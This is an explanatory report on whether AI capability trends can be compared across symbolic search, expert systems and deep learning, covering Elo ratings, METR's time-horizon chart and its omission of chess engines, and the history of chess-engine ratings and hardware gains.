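# Comparing AI capability trends across symbolic search, expert systems and deep learning

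## What a capability trend is, and three ways of building AI

A capability trend is a series of the best scores that artificial intelligence (AI) systems have reached on a task, ordered by date. Forecasters use these trends to describe how fast AI has improved and to estimate how good it will become. Including scores from the field's early decades gives forecasters more data, but researchers built those early systems with methods that have little in common with today's.

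In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In the 1980s, programs used a patient's findings to reach a diagnosis. In 2026 language models write and repair software. Playing a championship chess game, diagnosing a hard medical case and fixing a bug in a large program can each take a skilled person hours, so all three systems could go on a single chart that plots human hours against date. Whether they form a single trend depends on how each kind of system gets its results and on what a forecaster wants to use the trend for.

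### Three ways of building AI

A paradigm here means a broad way of building AI systems. The cases below involve three paradigms: symbolic search, expert systems and deep learning.

Symbolic search uses explicit rules to explore possible moves, plans or proofs, guided by a scoring function or rule of thumb. The classic account is Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They say that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator that produces candidates. In chess the test is easy to write because checkmate has an exact definition, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. So a chess program generates the legal moves, then the replies, then the replies to those, and scores the last positions it reaches with an approximate measure, such as material or the king's safety. Newell and Simon add that such measures are often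 wrong.

The number of positions grows very quickly as a program looks further ahead. If each side has 30 legal moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead means 810,000 positions, and a fifth turn brings that to about 24 million. Search programs therefore need heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten the work but carry no guarantee. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) explains the idea with the example of opening a safe. Trying every combination of its three dials is certain to work, but listening for the tumblers to drop is much quicker, though it may fail. The builders of a search program supply the rules of the domain, the scoring function and the heuristics. After that, a faster computer lets the program search deeper without any new ideas.

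An expert system applies rules or weighted facts that its builders wrote down from human specialists. Stefik recalls in *From Early Knowledge Systems to Distributed Intelligence* that the approach arose in reaction to research on chess, puzzles and toy worlds, which had relied on search and clever inference. Edward Feigenbaum and others held that the real source of power was knowledge. Buchanan and Shortliffe, who worked on the medical program MYCIN at Stanford, divide such a system into a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. The rules have the form "if A and B, then C", and the engine can chain them forward or backward. Forward chaining starts from the data. Given A, the rule "if A, then B" yields B, and "if B, then C" yields C. MYCIN mostly worked backward from a goal. To establish C, it found the rule that concludes C, then the rule that concludes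 B, and then prompted the physician to say whether A was true.

The hard part of building an expert system is getting the rules, a process Buchanan and Shortliffe call knowledge engineering. At Stanford, Shortliffe met repeatedly with two physicians to show them what followed from the rules they had stated, and they corrected the rules. A bigger computer does little for a program that lacks the right rule, and there is no obvious end to the rules that could be added. Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to encode common sense, had 24.5 million rules by 2017 and was still nowhere near general intelligence, according to *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a short history published by IEEE Spectrum in 2021. Search programs and expert systems are better kept separate when studying trends, because search programs improve with faster hardware, while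 expert systems depend on people adding knowledge. The IEEE Spectrum history instead groups Newell, Simon and the builders of expert systems in one "symbolist" camp.

Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on data or on the system's own play. A network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength. In the most common form of training, the computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the correct one, and adjusts every strength slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of these steps, the network turns new inputs into outputs by arithmetic alone, without anyone having written rules for the task.

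The builders choose the network's design and the goal of its training. They also supply data and computing power, and for decades they had too little of both. Forbus notes in *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective* that research on neural networks goes back to the 1950s, but only small ones were practical until recently. The web then provided the data, and graphics chips from the video-game industry provided the computing power. IEEE Spectrum reports that in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs had to sort more than a million images into 1,000 categories, a deep network had an error rate of 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. By 2017, many entrants were down to 5 percent. Training can require enormous amounts of data. Forbus cites a calculation that a person would have to live about 6,800 years to get as much exposure to Go as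 AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players.

Large language models (LLMs) belong to deep learning. They are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and do tasks. A reasoning model is an LLM further trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. These steps can resemble search, because the model may try one approach, drop it and start another, but no programmer wrote the list of moves or the scoring function.

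Many systems are hybrids. Forbus points out that AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero combine deep learning with a hand-built search routine. IEEE Spectrum describes a robotic hand from OpenAI that solved a Rubik's cube using both neural networks and symbolic AI. With LLMs, the mixing often happens in the harness (also called a scaffold), the software around a model that supplies tools, memory, prompts and retries. A harness can contain a calculator, a proof checker or a chess program. An LLM whose harness sent every position to a search program from the 1990s would earn a high chess rating, but very little of that performance would be due to deep learning.

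### Three senses of "one trend"

Someone who draws one line through results from different paradigms may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that the scores are comparable, meaning that they lie on one scale and come from tests run under similar conditions. A stronger claim is that the gains have a shared driver, such as more computing power or more training. The third, which forecasters usually want, is that the line has forecasting value, meaning that the earlier rate of progress helps predict the later rate.

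Two players' scores can be comparable even when the players have nothing else in common. Schaeffer, a researcher on game-playing programs, notes that in the 1997 chess match Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov about two. They were close enough in strength to play a real contest, so one scale fits them both. But chip speeds do not explain Kasparov's play, and his progress as a junior would not have helped predict Deep Blue's progress.

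The same thing can happen between two kinds of program. *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program* (Fogel, Hays and colleagues, 2004) reports that the measured ratings of chess programs rose steadily for five decades, most directly because of faster hardware and straightforward software optimisation. (Fogel and colleagues were presenting a program that learns, so they had some reason to draw the contrast sharply.) Suppose ratings had risen by 50 points a year, an invented figure, and a program whose skill comes from training then joined the list. Its rating would be comparable with the old ones if it played the same opponents. But the 50 points a year depended on how quickly chips improved and how much playing strength a faster chip added, so that rate can't be used to predict how much strength another month of training would add.

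A trend could still be useful for forecasting even if the methods behind it share no technical driver. If a series has kept roughly the same pace through several changes of method, the pace may come from something more general than any one method, perhaps the money and effort that move to a new approach when the old one stops producing gains. Showing this for a given task requires a record long enough to contain several such changes, and most AI tests are too new for that.

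### Elo ratings and common opponents

Chess has a well-tried common scale, the Elo rating. It is a score computed from game results, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result between them. If player A has the rating Ra and player B the rating Rb, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb - Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player with a 200-point lead the exponent is -0.5, 10^(-0.5) is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or about 76%. Over 100 games the stronger player should collect about 76 points. Arpad Elo, the physicist who devised the system, used the normal distribution instead of this formula, but it makes almost no difference here: the table in Elo's *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978) also has .76 for leads of 198 to 206 points.

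After an event, each rating moves by K × (actual score - expected score), where K is a constant the rating body chooses. With K at 32, the value the United States Chess Federation used, our 76% favourite gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat. Ratings that are too high or too low therefore drift towards values that fit the results.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Elo stresses that the number assigned to a given level of play is arbitrary, and 2000 for a strong club player was already a tradition when he took up the problem. Adding 500 to every rating on a list changes none of its predictions. If two groups of players have never met, one could shift either group's ratings by any amount without making the predictions for games within that group worse. A 2400 on one list therefore has no defined relation to a 2400 on the other until somebody plays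 in both groups. The chess site Lichess warns its users in *Chess rating systems* that ratings compare players only within one pool.

This is a practical problem for the history of AI. A program from 1985 and one from 2025 can be rated on the same scale if a chain of opponents links them, or if someone gets the old program running again and plays it against the new one. In a test with fixed questions, the questions take the place of opponents, so both systems must answer the same ones.

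Comparing systems through a chain of opponents relies on transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied Elo rankings of LLMs based on paired comparisons and found that individual ratings were volatile and that transitivity did not always hold. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that when results are sparse, Elo mostly gets the order of two given players right. Elo can still fail to put a whole list in a consistent order, even in data where a true order exists. A direct match between an old and a new system is therefore better evidence than a rating gap that rests on many intermediate opponents.

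### Doubling time

For scores that are amounts, such as minutes, forecasters often state the pace as a doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double if it grows at a constant percentage rate. If the best system handles 10-minute tasks today and the best one 21 months later handles 80-minute tasks, the task length has doubled three times (to 20, 40 and 80 minutes), so the doubling time is seven months. If a quantity grows from x1 to x2 in time t, its doubling time is t × ln 2/ln(x2/x1). The evaluation group METR reports a doubling time for the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

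An Elo rating has no meaningful doubling time. Elo puts his scale in the same class as Celsius temperature, where differences are meaningful but ratios are not, so a 2800 player is not twice as strong as a 1400 player. The ratio of a player's expected score to a fixed opponent's can double, however. Under Elo's formula, it grows tenfold every 400 points, so it doubles about every 120 points. A straight line in Elo points is therefore an exponential curve in this ratio, and whether progress in chess looks steady or explosive depends on which measure is plotted.

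A doubling time can also change abruptly. IEEE Spectrum cites an OpenAI analysis in which the computing power behind the largest AI training runs doubled every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. Annual growth rose from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of about 11.5. A forecaster who extended the old rate for two years from 2012 would have expected computing power to double, but at the new rate it would grow by a factor of about 130. Computing power is an input to AI, not a test score, so this series is not direct evidence about capability trends. However, the change came in the same year as the ImageNet result, when the field was changing paradigm.

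### Five checks

Each case below goes through the same five checks. They organize the material in this report and are not a standard method in the field.

1. **Same task and scoring.** A program that picks one disease from a fixed list and a program that may name ten candidates in free text can both have an "accuracy" of 70%, and the two figures mean different things.
2. **Same conditions.** This covers hardware, time, tools and whatever knowledge people supplied in advance. For an LLM it includes the harness.
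3. **Some systems of both kinds measured on the same items.** Without such an overlap there are two lists and no way to slide them into place.
4. **Same source of gains.** If one stretch of the series rose through faster chips and the next through more training data, the scores may be comparable, but the earlier slope is weak evidence about the later one.
5. **Whether a high score implies similar ability elsewhere.** Forbus describes how Amazon engineers use a model checker, a program that works through the possible sequences of events in a design, to find faults that appear only after more than 30 steps. Few people could do that unaided. The engineers first have to describe the design in formal logic, however, and skill at the checking implies no skill at the describing.

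Deep Blue, a diagnosis program from the 1980s and a language model from 2026 fail the first condition on this list because they never faced the same task. Hours of skilled human work give them a common unit, but to turn that unit into a scale, someone still has to decide which tasks belong in the test and which systems can take it.

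## METR's time-horizon chart: why it has no chess engine on it

The trend on METR's time-horizon chart can depend heavily on which AI systems are included. The chart plots the length of the software tasks that the best language models could complete at each date, measured by how long the tasks take people. Starting with GPT-2 in 2019, that length has doubled about every seven months. A game of chess takes people hours, so if the chart included Deep Blue's 1997 win, the line would stay flat for 28 years. Whether METR is right to leave chess engines out depends partly on how it calculates a time horizon.

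### From human hours to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses 170 tasks that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

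To get these times, METR had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average. METR counted only the successful attempts and took the geometric mean of their times, so 30 minutes and two hours average to one hour. For the 21 tasks without a successful timing, its researchers estimated the length.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores the attempts automatically. Kwa and colleagues turn every score into a success or a failure, with a pass mark that represents human performance. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the researchers fit a curve to that decline for each model:

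log(p/(1 - p)) = a - b·log2(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a human takes in minutes, and the logarithm on the left is natural. The fraction p/(1 - p) is the odds of success. The coefficient b sets how sharply those odds fall each time the task length doubles, and a raises or lowers the whole curve. At p = 0.5 the odds are even and the left side is zero, so log2(t) = a/b, and the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(a/b).

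Suppose a model succeeds in 77% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and in 23% of its attempts at four-hour tasks (both figures are invented). The log odds are 1.208 and -1.208. Going from 15 minutes to 240 takes four doublings, so b = 2.416/4 = 0.604. At 15 minutes log2(t) is 3.907, which gives a = 1.208 + 0.604 × 3.907 = 3.568. Then a/b is 5.907, and 2^5.907 is 60, so the model has a 50% time horizon of one hour. The same curve gives an 80% horizon. The odds there are 4 to 1, the log odds are 1.386, and t is about 12 minutes. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

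Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The horizon is two seconds for GPT-2 and about 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The fitted doubling time is 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A time horizon therefore depends on both the model and the set of tasks. It isn't the longest task the model has completed. It also isn't how long the model can work alone, as METR (2026) stresses in a note by one of the paper's main authors, because models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

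### The objection

In 2025, readers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI forecasters write, asked why the chart had no point for chess in its top left corner. The post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* raises the question as part of a longer argument, aimed mainly at people who used the chart to predict human-level AI before 2030.

One critique of METR's time-horizon chart points out that it mixes two kinds of model. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, seemed to have stalled in about 2023 at tasks of a few minutes, and the line kept rising because reasoning models were added. The critique classes what reasoning models do as search, but the chart leaves out other programs that search, even though they have long been better than people at hours-long tasks, first in chess and later in Go. Adding them would "totally flatten the slope of the line".

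One reader replied that base models had not stalled. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither a reasoning model, had horizons of 18 and 28 minutes, compared with nine for GPT-4o. The author answered that this still looked like slower growth than the reasoning models had shown. Their disagreement is about whether the trend for language models has a break, so it doesn't affect the part of the objection about chess.

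The author was less sure of this objection than of any other in the post, and made two concessions. The chart covers only software tasks, so a chess result has no obvious place on it. Reasoning models also seem far more general than even the most general game-playing programs, such as AlphaZero. The author still maintained that this slope came from a very specific choice of what to include.

In 2026 the author added a note at the top of the post: "It looks like I was wrong!" The note doesn't specify what was wrong, but it fits some of the claims better than others. The author had complained that the line had too few points, had written in a reply that progress seemed to be slowing, and had said that METR's results would be convincing if they held up. New models could prove those doubts wrong, and the horizons METR measured kept growing. The author may also have changed their mind about the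 claim that the chart doesn't justify forecasts of superintelligence before 2030, but nobody can check that claim against events yet. The author had already dropped another claim, that long tasks would stay very expensive for AI, after a reader suggested that developers could train cheaper models on the reasoning of expensive ones. The point about chess is arithmetic, so language models released since then can't change the effect of adding Deep Blue to the line.

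### Adding Deep Blue

If METR's time-horizon chart included Deep Blue in 1997 at four hours, an assumed length for a serious chess game, the record would be at least four hours from that year on.

| Date | System | Horizon on METR's tasks | Best so far, with Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue | none | 4 hours (assumed) |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 4 hours |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 4 hours |
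| April 2025 | o3 | 110 minutes | 4 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 320 minutes |

The 320-minute figure comes from *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update. METR added longer tasks for that version and removed some flawed ones, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

METR fits its trend only to models that were the best of their time. If Deep Blue counts, every language model before Claude Opus 4.5 drops out of the fit. That leaves two points, Deep Blue at 240 minutes and, 28.5 years later, Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. They give a doubling time of 28.5 × ln 2/ln(320/240), or about 69 years, compared with METR's seven months.

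The date when the flat stretch ends means little because it depends on how many hours a game counts as. At two hours, language models would have caught up in about autumn 2025, while at six, Claude Opus 4.5 would still be behind. It is also uncertain whether that model passed four hours, because METR's earlier estimate for it was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

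A bigger problem with the example is that it treats four hours, the length of one thing Deep Blue does well, as Deep Blue's time horizon. A horizon on METR's chart is the task length at which a curve fitted to results on 170 software tasks crosses 50% success. Deep Blue can't attempt any of those tasks, so it would be at the very bottom of the chart if it were measured the way GPT-2 was. The example therefore changes the tasks as well as the system, and most of the flattening comes from the change in tasks.

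A language model's time horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of models answering without written-out reasoning, computed a separate horizon for each model on each benchmark. Most were within about a factor of ten of the model's overall horizon, but benchmarks with longer tasks tended to give longer horizons. A test whose only task is a four-hour chess game is an extreme case of this.

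### One game or forty moves

Even if chess belongs on the chart, it isn't clear where to plot a chess engine. A four-hour game of forty moves could count as one four-hour task or as forty tasks of six minutes each.

The argument for splitting a chess game into separate moves is that the position on the board, plus a few details such as whether a player may still castle, contains everything needed to choose the next move. An engine can start afresh every time. Somebody repairing a large program, by contrast, has to work out what the next step is and often needs to remember what earlier failed attempts revealed. If a game is forty separate problems, Deep Blue's time horizon drops to six minutes, and GPT-4o had passed that by 2024 with a horizon of nine minutes.

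But splitting the game leaves out reliability. Suppose one serious mistake loses the game and each move carries the same independent risk of one. To get through forty moves safely half the time, a player needs a 0.5^(1/40) chance, or about 98.3%, of avoiding a serious mistake on each move. Kwa and colleagues name greater reliability as one of the main reasons horizons have grown, so a long run of moves without a blunder seems like something their measure should reward. Forty moves is also similar to the number of steps in METR's longer tasks. David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, said in episode 47 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, that models take roughly 10 to 50 actions on those tasks.

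Counting a game as one task is therefore reasonable, at least for a player who has to win the whole game. But another convention is also defensible, and switching between the two moves Deep Blue's point by a factor of forty. No result on METR's own tasks could settle which one to use.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR can use human time as its scale because longer tasks are generally harder for language models. Rein's explanation of this choice is directly relevant to chess. AI researchers used to rank systems by how few people could answer the same questions. By that standard, models that solved mathematics olympiad problems were geniuses, yet they often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR wanted to measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, regardless of the expertise involved. Rein made only modest claims for this approach.

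Rein's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take about a couple of minutes for people who know how. The second task is harder in an obvious sense, but completion time doesn't reflect that. Rein agreed that this was part of the design, since other benchmarks already measure expertise.

In chess, almost everything that separates a good player from a bad one is expertise of this kind. Beating a club player takes about four hours, and so does beating Kasparov. A 1980s engine that could beat only the club player would therefore get the same four-hour time horizon as Deep Blue, and so would a far stronger engine today. A chart in human hours would show decades of steady improvement in chess programs as a horizontal line. This is a good reason to keep chess off METR's chart, but it also weakens the objection, because the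 flat line wouldn't reflect how fast chess programs had improved.

The length of a chess game depends largely on the event's time limits. Under fast limits, the same two players finish in ten minutes. In METR's tests, a task takes as long as a competent person needs, though this varies with the person. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The contractors needed the extra time because they had more to find out, whereas players in a slow chess game have agreed to spend longer thinking.

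Human time isn't an even scale of difficulty for language models either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) recomputes the horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

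One could build a chess version of METR's test to see whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for a chess engine. It could include a checkmate in one move that takes a person seconds, an endgame that takes twenty minutes and a combination that takes an hour. A weak engine might well produce the usual curve, because it would miss combinations longer than it can search, and those also take people more time. A strong modern engine would probably solve nearly everything. Its success rate would barely fall as the tasks got longer, so b would be close to zero and a/b would no longer give a meaningful horizon.

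### Nine other benchmarks and a car

METR ran into the same problem when it looked beyond software. Its July 2025 study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, took published scores on nine existing benchmarks and estimated how long the tasks in each take people. Some benchmarks had scores for single tasks, or for groups of easy, medium and hard ones, so METR could fit both the horizon and the slope b. Others had only an overall percentage, and one number can't determine two unknowns. For those, METR assumed b = 0.6, the average on its original tasks, and found the horizon that reproduced the overall score. When METR tested this shortcut on the original tasks, the result was usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two.

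The researchers also corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions and lengthened the human times where many people had failed. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer through its screen, people succeeded 72.36% of the time, so the researchers divided the human times by 0.7236.

| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
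| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar, about two years behind |
| Tesla's self-driving software | separate method | about 0.6 doublings a year |
| Questions about videos | no usable horizon | none estimated |

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but the researchers call each result noisy. Some of the human times are also rough. For the mathematics contest AIME, the times come from one author's estimate of how long test-takers should spend on each question.

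METR also left a benchmark out of the main analysis if most models had a slope below 0.25 on it. At that slope, doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by only 28%, and METR judged that if the link between length and failure were any weaker, a time horizon wouldn't mean much.

Video questions show how weakly length can be linked to difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its horizon beyond 1,000 minutes. To test whether long irrelevant stretches explained this, METR ran a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on 3,000 questions for which annotators had marked the relevant parts of the video. The length of those parts made no clear difference to its accuracy. The researchers suspect that a longer video doesn't add more steps to answering a question.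 Video length is also a poor measure of how long a person would need, because a person can skip through a video.

SWE-Lancer is a set of freelance programming jobs with real payments attached. The price of a job also had no significant relation to whether o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, succeeded at it, though one would expect expensive jobs to take longer and be harder. According to METR's 2026 note, the reason is still unknown.

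The most relevant result for chess comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions for which METR had actual human times. With GPT-4 Turbo, a fairly weak model, success appeared to fall strongly as human time rose. With the much better Gemini 2.5 Pro, the relation was weak. The sample is small and the data are noisy. METR found the same weakening on video questions as models approached the top of the scale. So if a strong chess engine showed no relation between human time and success, the likely reason would be that the test was too easy for it. This need not be specific to search programs, since a language model that solved all of METR's software tasks would also produce a flat curve.

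Self-driving is the only entry in the study that doesn't come from a benchmark. METR used a different method for it, and noted that the average time between failures is already a sensible measure for a car. The self-driving trend is about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. METR therefore did track a specialised system, one that does a single job, in units of human time, but it gave that system its own line and did not combine it with the language models in a single trend.

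### Generality as a rule of admission

The caption of METR's original chart limits it to "generalist" agents, which excludes Deep Blue. This restriction may settle the matter by definition, because a chart that admits only language models will show the history of long tasks beginning with language models.

METR could drop the word "general" from its rule and lose very little. It could open the test to every system ever built, require each one to attempt all the tasks without special preparation, and publish the scores. Deep Blue would score zero. The test itself would then measure generality, and the trend line would stay the same.

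The chart's results therefore depend on which tasks METR chose. Rein explains that METR tests software skills because it worries most about AI that speeds up AI research or carries out cyberattacks, and both would need those skills. Rein adds that software is easy to score automatically and that developers have concentrated their efforts on it, and accepts that this focus could make AI look more capable than it is elsewhere. METR did not choose software to represent all human work. A group that cared about board games would have built a different test, and chess engines would have been at the top from the start.

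Language models aren't equally good at everything either. Their horizons for using a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and METR's 2026 note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Horizons also vary widely within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they are about 20 times longer on easily checked programming jobs than on METR's tasks, though its writer had expected a factor of four. Few tasks are easier to check than a chess game. The difference in generality between a chess engine and a language model is very large, but it is a difference of degree, so a chart that includes only "general" systems has to set a cutoff.

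METR has also been flexible about conditions at the early end of its series. Rein says that GPT-2 "totally, totally flops" in the harness that later models use, so METR tested it by another method. He couldn't recall exactly which, but suggested that it might have involved comparing the probabilities the model gave each answer to a multiple-choice question. The original GPT-3 was no longer available, so Kwa and colleagues tested a substitute that OpenAI describes as equivalent and plotted it at GPT-3's release date. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, lists the method's contested assumptions, including what counts as the same task for models of different eras. These adjustments are much smaller than the one Deep Blue would need, because GPT-2 answered some of the same short questions as its successors, while Deep Blue has no task of any length in common with the models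 on the chart.

Leaving chess engines out is right for forecasting language models, because the engines' gains came from a different source. The exclusion is a mistake when someone reads the chart as the history of AI's ability to do long tasks, because that history includes a machine that could do four hours of expert human work in 1997 but could do nothing else. Taking those four hours as a sign of general ability would have been badly wrong, and a long horizon on software tasks could mislead in the same way. METR's study of other domains is some evidence against this, since horizons in science questions and mathematics grew at rates similar to those in software. But those tests also have answers that are easy to check, and progress was several times slower in self-driving, the only area METR examined outside benchmarks.

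## Chess: one rating scale from hand-written search to neural networks

METR's chart doesn't include chess engines, but they have a much longer record of their own, measured in Elo points instead of hours. The rules of chess stayed the same throughout, and an old program can still play a new one, so these scores are easier to compare than almost any others in AI. The best engines' ratings also rose in a nearly straight line for decades. Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers* (2023) presents the series in a collection on artificial intelligence, where readers can easily take it as a picture of AI progress in general. The line doesn't show that, over the same decades, computers became many thousands of times faster, programmers kept rewriting the engines, and neural networks took over part of the work.

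### How a classical engine chooses a move

The moves, replies and further replies that an engine considers form a game tree. The engine scores the positions at the ends of the branches, then works backward, assuming each side picks its best move. Most branches can't affect the choice, so classical engines use alpha-beta pruning to skip them. For example, if White has two possible moves, the engine might find that the first leaves White a pawn ahead even after Black's best reply. If it then immediately finds a reply to the second that wins a knight for Black, it drops the second move without checking for even better replies, because that move is already worse than the first.

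Pruning can reduce the number of positions an engine has to score without changing the result of the search. With b legal moves at every turn and an even number of turns d, a full search has to score b^d final positions. With pruning, an engine that always tries the best move first has to score only 2 × b^(d/2) - 1. For 30 moves and four turns, that is 1,799 positions instead of 810,000. No engine orders its moves perfectly, so programmers add rules of thumb about which moves to try first, such as captures.

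The hand-written evaluation function that supplies the scores counts a queen as about nine pawns and a rook as about five. Engines can also look up recommended early moves in an opening book. Near the end of the game, they can use endgame tables, which hold the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. A computer finds these results in advance by working backward from checkmate. Tables for seven pieces take up 140 terabytes but add only about 50 Elo points, according to Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), and opening books add little.

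Deep Blue was an engine of this kind running on exceptional hardware, with 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built only for chess. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) report in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that Deep Blue's designers expected to gain 200 Elo points from every tenfold increase in speed. It beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in 1997, but six games are too few to establish a rating. Engines on ordinary PCs passed the best human ratings about nine years later.

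### The Swedish rating list

The best-known series of engine ratings comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), whose members play programs against each other at tournament time limits. In 1984 the top entry was the Novag Super Constellation, rated 1631 on a 4 MHz processor. By July 2020 the top rating had risen to 3558, an average gain of about 54 points a year.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looks for jumps in this series between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology to inform forecasts about AI, assumes a linear trend and calculates how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented. Every jump equalled less than ten years of progress. The biggest exception to "otherwise very regular progress" came in 2008 and equalled four years, or a little over 200 points at the average pace.

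SSDF changed its test hardware at the same time. It had run all its programs on a 1.2 GHz Athlon with 256 MB of memory, and it moved some of them to a 2.4 GHz quad-core machine with 2 GB. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, also took the top spot. In a 2013 report quoted by AI Impacts, Katja Grace tried to separate the two effects. Two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, recorded large jumps when the new Rybka appeared, though neither had changed its hardware. The jump on the SSDF list was about 120 points bigger, and the average program on that list gained about the same amount at the time. Faster computers therefore probably account for about half of the four-year jump and Rybka for the rest. Hippke, replying to a reader in 2021, called the jump an artefact of the SSDF list and said that similar lists don't have it. Grace's comparison contradicts this and is more specific. AI Impacts mentions no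 recalibration of the scale in 2008.

Even so, the smoothness of this series is weak evidence about changes of paradigm, because it ends in 2018, two years before Stockfish, the engine at the top of the list, began using neural networks. Nearly all the programs that set the record from 1984 to 2018 were classical engines with hand-written evaluation, so the straight line shows how one paradigm developed as computers got faster.

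AI Impacts also estimates, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), that machines took about 49 years to cross the range of human ability, from beginner level in 1957 to 2006, when SSDF rated Rybka 1.2 at 2902 and Kasparov's rating was 2851. The end of that period is much better documented than the start. The 1957 figure, a rating of about 800, comes from a diagram in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gives no source for it, and another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in around 1950. Ending the period with Deep Blue's win would shorten it to 40 years. With any of these dates, computers took decades to get from beginner to champion level.

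### Faster machines or better programs

Thompson and colleagues estimated how much hardware contributed to chess ratings, using data on 31 programs from 1957 to 2019. The ratings were based on results against people up to 2006 and on computer championships after that. Computing power grew by a factor of about 100 million over the period. Each tenfold increase was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. Thompson and colleagues attribute the remaining 12% to other factors, such as better algorithms.

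That division attributes too much of the gain to hardware. Computers got faster and programmers had new ideas, both at a fairly steady rate, so computing power and the stock of ideas both grew as ratings rose. Even if all the gains had come from new ideas, computing power would still have correlated strongly with playing strength. Thompson and colleagues answer the general worry about causation by citing engineering tests in which more computing power improves a program's results. Nobody disputes this for chess, but such tests don't show how much of the historical gain came from hardware. Measuring that requires running new programs on old machines, or old programs on new ones.

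Hippke did the first of these in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), using Stockfish 8, a classical engine from 2016. He simulated older hardware by limiting how many positions the engine could search, then used benchmark results to work out which year's hardware could have searched that many in a tournament game. He estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's 1997 level on a PC from 1994. His follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), uses direct measurements of Stockfish's speed on old processors and moves the date to 1997. PC engines of the period reached that level only in about 2006, so better software was worth up to about ten years of hardware progress.

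The second set of runs also shows that the number of points per doubling is not fixed. Hippke started from 17.5 million positions per move and kept halving that number.

| Positions searched per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Each row has a sixteenth of the computing power of the row above. The first cut lowers the rating by 97 points and the last by 899, while the average from Thompson and colleagues would imply a drop of about 290 each time. Individual steps are noisy, especially near the top, where Hippke played only 100 games per step and measured differences as small as 14 points, but the overall curve still shows that extra speed helps a weak engine far more than a strong one. The 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power therefore reflect a period in which programmers were also improving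 the engines.

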